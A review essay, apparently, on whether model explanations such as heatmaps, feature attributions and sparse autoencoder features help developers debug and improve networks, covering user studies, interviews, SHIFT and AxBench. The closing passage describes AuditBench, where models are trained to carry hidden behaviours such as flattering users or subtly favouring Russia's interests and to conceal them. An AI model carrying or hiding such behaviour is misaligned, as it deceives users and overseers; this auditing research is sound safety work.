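In exploratory analyses of the 2024 study, lower confidence tended to go with more accurate answers, the opposite of what the 2020 survey found. This may be because the questions were different. The survey compared confidence with people's ability to read a value off a chart. The 2024 questions often required people to work out what the chart implied about the model, which they can be bad at even if they read charts well.

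### Guessing ages with good, faulty and random maps

The clearest evidence that a picture doesn't automatically increase reliance comes from a deep image network. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most participants saw the network's prediction, and some also saw a saliency map made with Integrated Gradients. The predictions always came from the same network, but the researchers used three kinds of map:

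- Good maps came from the network that made the predictions. They mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face.
- Faulty maps came from a second network, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background depended on the person's age. They often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- Random maps highlighted areas near the edge of the photograph and had nothing to do with any network.

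This design separates the quality of the explanation from the quality of the model, which most studies vary together.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and good map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and faulty map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI "teammate" named Pat, no map | 8.0 |

The network alone was off by 8.5 years on average. Seeing its prediction helped people considerably, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Giving the network a name and a picture worked as well as showing a good map.

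The researchers also measured what they call trust, the distance between a person's guess and the network's prediction. This distance measures reliance. If the network predicts that a 50-year-old is 40, a guess of 41 shows high reliance and is wrong by nine years, while a guess of 48 shows less reliance and is wrong by two.

None of the maps significantly changed this distance, even when the network's prediction was inaccurate and a faulty map could have usefully warned people not to follow the prediction. But the confidence intervals don't rule out moderate effects. A good map could have brought guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the prediction, or a random map could have pushed them up to 1.48 years further away. These would be changes of 30–40%.

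Participants rated whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable. Good maps averaged 5.37 out of 7, faulty maps 5.05 and random maps 4.71. The question combined two ideas, and a map that highlights a patch of wall may be easy to understand without being reasonable. Still, the ratings suggest that a questionnaire would have been a poor way to identify the useless maps.

Some participants noticed the problem and followed the predictions anyway. One thought the network had recognised faces poorly, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was sensible, because the predictions did come from a good network. Participants could also compare each predicted age with the face. People who can't make that kind of comparison might depend more on the map.

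### Agreeing with wrong answers about bees

Some explanations may increase reliance specifically on wrong predictions. For *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) recruited 1,200 online workers to identify three similar species of wild bee. Each person labelled ten photographs alone, ten with help from a deep network and ten more alone.

People were more accurate with the network's help, but adding an explanation to its prediction made no significant difference. The table shows how often people chose the same species as the network when it was wrong.

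| What participants saw | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 47.3% |
| Prediction and the network's confidence | 52.3% |
| Both, plus concepts from CoProNN | 47.7% |
| Both, plus concepts from TCAV | 45.3% |
| Both, plus similar training images (Gradient Similarity) | 63.0% |
| Both, plus similar training images (Representer Point Selection) | 69.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, explanations make people copy wrong predictions more often. In these figures, this is true only of explanations that use similar training images. The groups that saw concepts agreed with wrong predictions slightly less often than the group that saw the prediction and the network's confidence.

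Similar images may be persuasive because the method selects training images that the network classified the same way. When the network mistakes one species for another, the user sees three pictures that appear to support the mistake. Overall accuracy didn't noticeably differ between the groups, so people who saw these images probably followed the right predictions more often too. If so, the images increased reliance without helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

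Chiaburu and colleagues also report that people became less uncertain when they had the network's help. They calculated uncertainty from how much the workers' answers to each photograph varied, and did not ask anyone how sure they were. Answers vary less when most people copy the same prediction, so the drop in uncertainty may be another sign of reliance, and it is weak evidence that people felt more confident.

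### Steering a network's attention

People might understand a network better if they can change something and see the effect. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a deep network that answers questions about photographs. Before seeing each answer, participants predicted whether it would be right.

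The network has an attention map, a grid of 14 by 14 weights that determines how much each part of the photograph contributes to the answer. One group of participants could draw a new map after seeing the network's answer. The program then multiplied the image features by the drawn map:

$$F'_{ijk} = m_{ij}F_{ijk}$$

Here $F_{ijk}$ is the value of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $m_{ij}$ is the weight that the participant drew there. If someone marks only a skateboard, the feature values elsewhere shrink, and the network produces a new answer based mostly on the skateboard. The edit changes one answer but not the network's trained weights.

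The study split 90 participants into six groups of 15. Overall, all five groups that saw explanations predicted whether the network was right better than the control group did. The improvement was statistically significant when the network was wrong, which is when people most need a warning. This counts against the general claim that explanations only make people more confident.

The group that could edit the map was more confident than the other groups with explanations, but its predictions were less accurate. The researchers nevertheless conclude that interactive explanations are effective in "building a better mental model of the AI system". Their results don't support this, because higher confidence with lower accuracy suggests that the group understood the system less well, or at least had a less realistic view of it.

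Editing may not have caused the lower accuracy. Participants generally improved with practice, and the editing group got less of it because drawing maps took time and sessions lasted up to an hour. People in this group completed about 68 trials each, compared with about 122 in the group that saw the same kind of map without editing it. The groups were also small, and the paper gives no significance test for the differences in confidence or accuracy between the editing group and the others.

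Another result from the same study helps explain why people misjudge explanations. People who found an explanation more helpful were better at predicting whether the network would be right when its answer was right, but worse when its answer was wrong. We would expect this if explanations that seem helpful mainly persuade people that the answer will be right.

### What correcting a model does to opinions of it

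Giving feedback can also lower people's opinion of a model, as it did in the 2026 study of an object-detection system. This is compatible with the results for attention maps, because the attention-map study measured how sure people were of their own predictions, and people can become more certain that a model is bad.

People who correct a model have to look for its mistakes, so they may notice more of them. Whether this improves their judgement of the model depends on how accurate it is. If a model is right 80% of the time, a user whose estimate of its accuracy falls from 90% to 82% after giving feedback is better informed, but one whose estimate falls from 80% to 65% has become too pessimistic.

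Seeing results improve may raise users' confidence in their own corrections. The developers who tested DeepFuse rated it highly after they saw accuracy rise. They had good reason to think the new network scored better, but less reason to credit their corrections, because ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

An explanation can mislead people even when it is completely accurate. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, distinguishes this from the problem Eiband and colleagues studied in 2019, whether people trust "placebic" explanations that contain no useful information. Xuan and colleagues used genuine explanations of two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and decision trees, so participants' mistakes couldn't come from an explanation that misrepresented the model.

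Two hundred online participants saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of the statements was true or false. For example, a bar chart might show that glucose was the most important measurement overall. It didn't show whether a higher body mass index would increase the predicted risk, because the bars gave only the size of each effect, not its direction.

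| Explanation | Correct on statements the explanation settled |
|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements affect the prediction | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual (the smallest change that would alter the prediction) | 53% |
| The full model | 50% |

Participants did much worse on statements that the explanations didn't give enough information to judge. They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer.

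Participants in this study rated their confidence from 0 to 100, so we can roughly estimate overconfidence. When the explanations were enough to tell whether a statement was true, average confidence was 72 and average accuracy was 64%, a gap of about 8 points. When they were not enough, average confidence was 67 and accuracy was below 39%, a gap of at least 28 points.

For all four kinds of explanation, people who correctly understood what the explanation showed were more confident than those who didn't. For the open statements, people who were wrong were more confident than those who were right, but the difference was significant only for the bar chart and the full model.

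The answer options may account for part of this reversal. An unsure participant might choose "cannot infer" because it sounds cautious, and would be correct despite low confidence whenever that was the right answer. The researchers found that less confident participants chose this option only slightly more often. Participants chose it fewer than two times on average, although it was the right answer to four of the eight statements.

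Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand. Their evidence is mixed. People found the full model much harder to understand than the bar chart, but weren't significantly better at recognising what it left open. Support for the claim comes mainly from counterfactuals.

Saliency maps can lead to the same kind of mistake. A viewer may correctly see where the network found evidence but also feel sure of a diagnosis that the map doesn't support.

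### How far the results apply to developers

Nobody in these six studies retrained a model, and the people whose jobs come closest to that worked with models simpler than deep networks.

| Study | Participants | Model | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | 208 people with machine-learning experience | GAM or decision trees | Nothing in the survey |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2024 | 119 practitioners | GAM or decision trees | Their own analysis code |
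| Chu and colleagues | 1,058 online workers | Deep image network | Nothing |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 1,200 online workers | Deep image network | Nothing |
| Alipour and colleagues | 90 people | Deep network for questions about images | In one group, single answers |
| Xuan and colleagues | 200 people, mostly without technical training | Logistic regression or decision tree | Nothing |

Developers of deep networks probably misread charts too, because practitioners made these mistakes with models that are easier to explain. A heatmap adds the risk that the explanation itself is wrong. The results on reliance apply less well to developers, because the online workers decided one prediction at a time whether to follow the model, whereas a developer decides whether to release or repair a model and can run more tests first.

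Experience may make people more cautious. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts used explanatory charts in a tool for building models without programming. Novices tended to be more trusting, while experts more often found the explanations incomplete. The researchers concluded that the explanations improved confidence, but they had no comparison group without explanations. At least 80% of participants completed each task, but the tasks involved producing and analysing charts, so the study doesn't show whether participants' confidence in the model was justified.

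*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from interviews and observations of 23 data scientists. Curiosity drove novices' use of interpretability tools, while experts were more cautious and cared more about efficiency. But caution alone doesn't make people accurate, since in the 2024 experiment more experience with machine learning didn't stop practitioners from settling for plausible answers.

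In the studies of people improving or repairing models, confidence and results also didn't always rise together. The most successful EXMOS group didn't report significantly more trust. In one DEFault++ scenario, participants became more confident but chose the right repair only slightly more often.

### How much confidence does a clean heatmap justify?

An explanation should make a developer more confident only as far as it would have looked different if the model were faulty. Suppose a developer has corrected a network that relied on a hospital tag, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the correction worked. The new heatmap no longer highlights the tag. If a repaired network would produce such a map 95% of the time and a network that still used the tag would produce one 60% of the time, the odds that the repair worked become

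$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.95}{0.60}\approx 1.58$$

This is a probability of about 61%. The figures are invented but plausible, since Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can look similar whether or not a network relies on a tag. A developer who was 90% sure after seeing the clean map would be overconfident, even if the repair had worked.

Suppose the developer then adds the tag to new X-rays and the predictions stay the same. If a repaired network would pass this test 95% of the time and a faulty one only 5% of the time, passing multiplies the odds that the network is repaired by 19, to about 30 to 1. The developer can then be about 97% confident, provided that the heatmap and test results are otherwise independent. Without the heatmap, passing the test would still justify 95% confidence.

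## What do developers do with explanations in their own work?

Developers mostly use explanations to check and debug models before release, and to persuade colleagues that a model is sound. Developers of image networks value heatmaps, but they say that searching for informative ones is exhausting and that it is hard to turn what they see into a fix. This evidence comes from interviews, so it shows how developers say they work, but not how often explanations improved a model.

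### Explanations mostly stay with the engineers

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't use explanation tools. The others, from about 20 organisations, discussed how their employers used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

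Machine-learning engineers were the most common users of explanations, ahead of customers and other people affected by a model's decisions. The most common explanations scored how much each input contributed to a single prediction, as a saliency map does for pixels. Nobody reported deploying explanations of a whole model, although some of the more successful experiments on finding faults used them.

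Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments, five of which had engineers as the users. Two of the five involved image models, one for detecting smiles and one for detecting objects. The paper also gives the criterion each organisation used to compare explanation methods. All eight criteria are mathematical, such as whether the scores for the inputs add up to the model's output. None measures whether engineers found a fault or improved the model, so an organisation could choose the best-scoring method without learning whether it helped anyone.

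Engineers used the explanations largely to check whether the most important inputs made sense to them or to an expert in the subject. Organisations generally treated the expert's judgement as correct. A mismatch can expose a spurious correlation, but a match doesn't rule one out, because a heatmap can look right while the network relies on a misleading cue.

The data scientists without tools hoped for more specific help with understanding why a model did badly on certain inputs and deciding which features to drop and what data to collect. One wondered whether a model with 60 features would work as well with five. Retraining the model with five features would answer that directly, though an explanation could suggest which five to try. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led these interviews, and that may have encouraged participants to see explanations as the solution.

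### Persuading colleagues

Explanations also help people with different jobs discuss a model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and software. They recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals, looking for people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate a model's results.

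The developers examined individual cases, ranked features by importance and compared versions of a model. Many had tried LIME and SHAP, and often felt uneasy about them. A data scientist in finance said that LIME gave him very different results depending on the random seed. This is a serious problem for debugging, because when an explanation changes after a repair, the developer can't tell whether the repair or the seed caused the change.

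Developers often took their findings to people who knew the subject, such as doctors, business analysts and auditors. Hong and colleagues call them "model breakers" because their job is to find problems. At one healthcare company, these discussions revealed incorrectly coded features and others that had too much influence on the model. Most of the experiments on finding faults tested people working alone, so they may underestimate how much explanations help when developers can show them to such experts.

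The same discussions can also reduce scrutiny. The data scientist in finance said that sharing plots and other information with auditors and lawyers gradually won their trust. His team then had more freedom over which models it used and how closely it monitored them. This is reasonable if the plots are good evidence that the models work, but the experiments on confidence found that people often misread such plots. An auditor who misreads one may remove a check that would have caught a fault.

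One team reduced users' need for explanations by adding constraints to the model, for example that a higher grade or law-school test score could never count against an applicant. Users could rely on this rule for every applicant, whereas an explanation of a single prediction covers only one applicant. Constraints like this are harder to write for images, because individual pixels have no meaning that a rule could refer to.

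People who have experience with the tools still need help. In *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. Although their tasks varied, they had nearly identical difficulties formulating the problem, coordinating with colleagues and working without standard practices. Seven practitioners then tried early designs for new tools. The researchers concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching during their work. Eighteen people at one company can't represent the whole industry.

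### Five developers and their heatmaps

The most detailed account of heatmaps in practice comes from interviews that Sun and colleagues held before they designed DeepFuse. They interviewed five developers of convolutional networks for about an hour each. The developers had three to eight years of machine-learning experience, and their networks detected fake receipts, faces and other objects. The researchers chose developers who already used heatmaps, so the interviews can't show how popular heatmaps are.

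The developers used explanations because they wanted networks that would work on unfamiliar images, and they thought a network that relied on the wrong part of a picture would probably fail on new ones. One developer used heatmaps to compare two network designs, because each worked well on different tasks and he couldn't tell why from the error rates.

The developers first complained about the amount of searching. They had to choose images, write code to produce and arrange the maps, guess what the fault was, and then find more images to check the guess. One had a network with more than 4,000 classes and could examine only a few major ones. At three seconds per map and ten maps per class, 4,000 classes would take 33 hours. Another developer's team had built its own website where members could upload images and discuss the maps.

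The developers also couldn't tell whether a few bad heatmaps showed a pattern or noise. One said that judging a network by selected heatmaps often felt like "cherry picking". Another said he had no way to measure how much a problem mattered across the whole dataset.

Random sampling would help developers estimate how common a problem is. Suppose a developer draws 50 wrong predictions at random and five of their maps highlight the background. The share among all wrong predictions is then probably between 3% and 22% (a 95% confidence interval). The developer can repeat this with 50 correct predictions. If their maps highlight the background equally often, the highlighting doesn't explain the errors, although the network may still be relying on the background. A developer who searches for bad maps until five turn up can't estimate either share.

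Repairing the network was the hardest step. One developer found that the maps for his network's mistakes were "totally unreasonable", but he couldn't tell from them what to change, and many of the failures remained unsolved. He wanted a drawing tool that would let him direct the network to the parts of an image it had missed. Another had added training images to balance the class that was failing, with disappointing results. Sun and colleagues write that every participant found it difficult to change a network's behaviour, but their summary table lists this difficulty for only two of the five.

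The developers wanted better heatmaps mainly to get better predictions. One said he would lose interest in improving a network's attention if accuracy didn't rise too. Another would probably reject a new tool that took more effort than his current checks. The researchers therefore designed DeepFuse to automate much of the work.

### Asking for a remedy

Some developers would like the tool to propose the repair as well. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked people how they test, debug and repair networks. Their sign-up survey drew 228 responses, but many were invalid. The preliminary results come from only four interviews, all with academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience.

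Participants used commercial tools that record and plot training runs, but also relied on print statements, their own scripts and manual checks of the data. One preferred to ask ChatGPT to write debugging code. Participants wanted tools that would analyse a training run and recommend specific fixes, much as UMLAUT does. One said that if the test loss kept rising, the tool should suggest a lower learning rate, more layers or more data.

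This example also shows why such advice needs testing, because a rising test loss often means that the network is overfitting, and adding layers can make that worse. The participants thought a tool could automate simple checks, such as whether data had the right dimensions, but that unexpected failures would still need human judgement.

Two developers told Zohra and Johnson about repairs that did not need a heatmap. One noticed that a network was especially bad at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so he found more data containing such names and retrained the network. The other checked the smallest and largest value in each layer, found that the activations in the middle layers had grown far too large, and fixed this with normalisation. Tools that automatically report simple measurements, such as errors by group and the range of activations in each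 layer, may save developers more time than better pictures would.

### Do published findings change models?

Research on explanations might also improve models indirectly, when people use published findings about how networks work to design better ones, perhaps without looking at an explanation themselves. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, looked for this influence in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They studied "interpretability and analysis" research, which they define as any work that aims to better understand how NLP systems behave or work internally.

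They first built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting with every paper from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023 and adding the papers that these cited or that cited them. A few famous papers can dominate an average, so the researchers compared fields with the citation success index:

$$\text{CSI}(A,B) = P(c_a > c_b)$$

Here $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the citation counts of two papers published in the same year, one drawn at random from field $A$ and the other from field $B$. Suppose three papers in field $A$ have 2, 10 and 40 citations, and three in field $B$ have 1, 8 and 500. Field $B$'s average is nearly ten times as high, but the paper from field $A$ has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 56%. In 2023, the index for interpretability and analysis against machine translation was 57.1%. Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers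 came from other fields, although a program predicted the field of most papers from their titles and abstracts.

The researchers also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability and analysis. Only nine said that research in that area had no effect on their work.

| Effect on respondents' work | People who work on interpretability and analysis | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
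| Gave them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changed their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helped them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

All three effects can occur without anyone changing a model. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. People who worked on it rated its effect on progress lower than others did. When asked about engineering large language models, 31% of respondents said the research wasn't important, the highest share for any of the five areas in the survey. Respondents were mostly researchers, including many doctoral students, and only one was an industry practitioner who didn't do research, so we can learn little about commercial development from the survey.

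Mosbach and colleagues annotated 556 papers by topic and type of contribution. Of these, 456 were papers from other fields that Semantic Scholar, a research search engine, had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers. Over a third of the 456 proposed new methods. The researchers present these papers as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability and analysis research doesn't influence improvements to models.

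The examples show that some researchers build on interpretability and analysis work, but they are weaker evidence about explanations. The definition of such work is broad enough to include datasets for measuring stereotypes in models, and some of the new methods were built on these datasets. Such a dataset can reveal that a model is biased without explaining why. The study's researchers also selected the 456 papers because they were highly influenced by such work, and they don't report how often other NLP papers propose new methods.

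Of the 50 most-cited papers from other fields, 22 were highly influenced by at least one interpretability and analysis paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges findings from interpretability and analysis research but probably isn't driven by them.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reads the same 2024 study less favourably. It says that interpretability research's influence is mostly conceptual, and that most citations don't credit the research with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. The closest result to this in the 2024 study is that other researchers cite influential interpretability and analysis papers most often as background, less often for their methods and least often to compare results. Mosbach is a co-author of both papers.

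Both readings can be true, because a finding can inspire dozens of new methods even if most of the papers that cite it mention it only in the introduction. Neither shows how well the new methods worked, or whether their inventors would have thought of them anyway.

### Should researchers have to show a practical benefit?

Orgad and colleagues argue that the field should judge interpretability research partly by whether it is actionable. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without an insight, and that serves a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They assess research by how precisely the researchers specify the action (concreteness) and how well they have shown that it works (validation).

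Here is how three cases from the earlier sections would fare:

| Case | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor wants an eye-disease network to give one sign less importance in mild cases | Medium: names the change but not how to make it | None: nobody retrained the network |
| Zeiler and Fergus redesign AlexNet | High: gives the filter size and stride | Lower error, but no version with only those two changes |
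| UMLAUT suggests a repair | High: often gives a line of code | A controlled study of planted bugs, but no accuracy figures for the repaired networks |

The best argument for this standard is that using an explanation also tests whether it is true. If a researcher says that part of a network causes an error, changing that part should remove the error without affecting anything else. An explanation that merely looks convincing should fail this test. Orgad and colleagues think researchers have set too low a bar by comparing explanation methods mainly with one another. They want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as fine-tuning, and they admit that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability does better.

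Even with this standard, it is still hard to tell what caused an improvement. Most of the gain in DeepFuse's test, for instance, came from ordinary fine-tuning, so someone who checked only whether the action worked would have given the explanations far too much credit. A decision counts as an action only if people would have decided differently without the insight, but showing this takes a control group, which the six-point checklist at the end of the paper doesn't include.

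A 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues focuses more on practical work. According to Orgad and colleagues, they favour a "pragmatic" approach in which researchers try to solve specific problems instead of only reverse-engineering networks, and measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks that stand in for the real goal. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to Nanda, contrasts this with the "ambitious" aim of understanding a network completely from the bottom up, and suggests that each side is right about something important and misses something.

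With a measurable proxy task, researchers can quickly find out that an idea doesn't work, while those trying to understand a whole network may go on for years without a clear sign of failure. But success on the proxy might not carry over to the real goal, as may have happened with DeepFuse's green-star images. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several proxies and testing the final method on the real problem.

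People who want practical results also disagree about which results are desirable. Orgad and colleagues count both safer and more accurate models as successes. They place Nanda among those who regard safety as the only proper goal. Some writers see performance gains as a drawback, because research that makes AI systems safer can also make them more powerful. On that view, a heatmap that led to a more accurate network wouldn't necessarily be a success.

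David Bau defends research driven by curiosity. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argued in 2025 that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful, so demanding immediate applications could eliminate the most valuable ones. Concept scores give this argument some support. The original TCAV paper didn't report an improved network, but researchers later used the same kind of concept direction to correct networks.

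In reply, Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary and say they don't expect every paper to have an immediate use. They only want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible. A stronger reply is that if nobody can predict what will be useful, there is reason to support a variety of research, but this doesn't show that research driven by curiosity produces useful techniques more often than work on practical problems does. Work on practical problems can lead to unexpected discoveries too.

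Some respondents to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues rejected usefulness as the measure altogether. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." That is a good reason to study neural networks, even if the research doesn't lead to better models, but it gives developers no reason to adopt an explanation tool. A researcher who claims that a tool helps developers improve their networks still needs to test that claim.

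Measurement could partly settle the disagreement over whether exploratory or problem-driven research is more useful. Someone could take 100 papers of each kind from the same year, follow the later work that cites them, and count the model changes that lowered error or fixed a fault on fresh data. Citation data like that of Mosbach and colleagues would supply the links between papers. The slow part would be reading the later papers closely enough to judge whether the earlier finding prompted each change.

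## Do explanations of large language models lead developers to change them?

In demonstrations, researchers have used explanations to repair language models, but public accounts of developers doing this in ordinary work are rare. The most convincing demonstration removed nearly all the gender bias from a small classifier. In tests where AI systems took the developer's place, tools that read a model's activations helped find some planted faults but didn't help predict behaviour that nobody had planted.

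### From heatmaps to features

A large language model is a transformer trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token. Like a heatmap, highlighting the tokens that influenced an answer leaves the viewer to guess which property of those tokens mattered. Individual neurons aren't much easier to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits the model's activations into parts called features, which people usually find easier to interpret. It rewrites the activations $x$ at one point in the model as

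$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the features do not reproduce. Training reduces the error but also penalises the sum of the feature activations, so most features are zero for any given token.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reproduce the activations exactly with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The feature activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours using the third feature alone.

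The features have no names, so a person works out what each one responds to by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which words become more or less likely when it is turned off. Another language model can label long lists of features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 64 features for every number in the activations. Online workers rated these features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons. The autoencoders' reconstruction error accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the activations, so even someone who understood every feature would miss part of what the model computes.

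Newer tools produce sentences instead of a list of features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic researchers introduced the natural language autoencoder in May 2026. It uses one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to get explanations without labelled examples.

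### Switching off 55 features

Marks and colleagues also proposed SHIFT, a way for a person to correct a classifier by judging its features. They tested it on a classifier that predicted profession from short professional biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million weights. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

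The correction had five steps:

1. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each feature to zero. They used a calculation based on Integrated Gradients, because trying every feature separately would take too long.
2. They kept the 67 features and other components with the largest effects, and worked out what each feature responded to.
3. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the task. Some of these promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.
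4. They set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier ran.
5. In a further version, they then retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

The table compares the results with several alternatives. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
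| Concept bottleneck method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with the balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is a large measured improvement. With retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no male nurses or female professors. Unlike the bird classifier that went from "lake" to "water", it didn't become biased again when retrained on biased data, perhaps because few of the remaining features carried information about gender.

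The researchers judged the features themselves. They present SHIFT as a way to remove cues that nobody knows about in advance, but they had chosen these biographies because gender and profession are linked in them. A developer who didn't suspect that gender was a cue might have kept some of the 55 features.

It's also hard to tell how much the judgement of individual features contributed. SHIFT matched the accuracy of a version that chose 55 features using the balanced labels, and Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that their judgements were highly informative. But any two sets of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43, so even a random choice would have switched off most of the same ones. The difference in worst-group accuracy (76.0% against 62.9%) suggests it did matter which 12 they kept. Switching off 55 at random would test this directly, but their comparison doesn't include that.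 It also leaves out the obvious repair for someone who already suspects gender, which is to delete first names and words such as "she" from the biographies.

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong cue. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method, instead sets the unwanted directions to zero during training, so the network has to learn the task from the remaining ones. It may still find the same cue elsewhere. If the developer suppresses a direction for female pronouns, for example, the network could learn to use first names. Both methods depend on somebody correctly judging which directions are unwanted.

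### Is a feature a good way to control a model?

Developers can also use a feature to make a model do something more often. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. For instance, turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should make the model mention the bridge.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with ordinary ways of controlling a model. They used two language models with about 2 and 9 billion weights, and samples of 500 concepts. Each method had to make the model follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. Another language model then scored the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), its relevance to the instruction ($r$) and its fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

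$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that ignores the question and writes only about the bridge therefore scores zero.

AxBench also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a passage. The table reports detection as the probability that the method scores a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

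| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
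| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Asking the model for the concept worked best. Autoencoder features chosen by their labels were the worst method in this table at detecting concepts, well behind a program that counts words. Choosing features with labelled examples closed that gap but did not improve steering, so a feature that reliably indicates a concept isn't necessarily good for producing it.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels. A program wrote the labels, which often described particular words instead of broader ideas. If a label is wrong, the experiment steers the model towards the wrong thing.

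A partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), supports this explanation. Its features, selected and labelled with a supervised procedure, came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. That is a big improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison. Using a supervised procedure also removes some of the appeal of autoencoders, which find features without supervision.

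AxBench tests whether features are good controls for concepts the developer can already name, not whether reading the features tells the developer something new. Nobody in the experiment examined a model, suspected a fault or chose what to change. SHIFT's result is compatible with AxBench's, because SHIFT used features to find and remove an unwanted cue, whereas AxBench tested whether they could make a named concept appear. A developer could reasonably use features to find a problem and then fix it by fine-tuning or prompting.

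### AI agents as the users of explanations

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask others to discover it. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Four teams are too few to compare many tools, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task. They trained copies of a model with 70 billion weights to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they used two ways of training it in and two ways of training the model not to reveal it, which produced 56 models.

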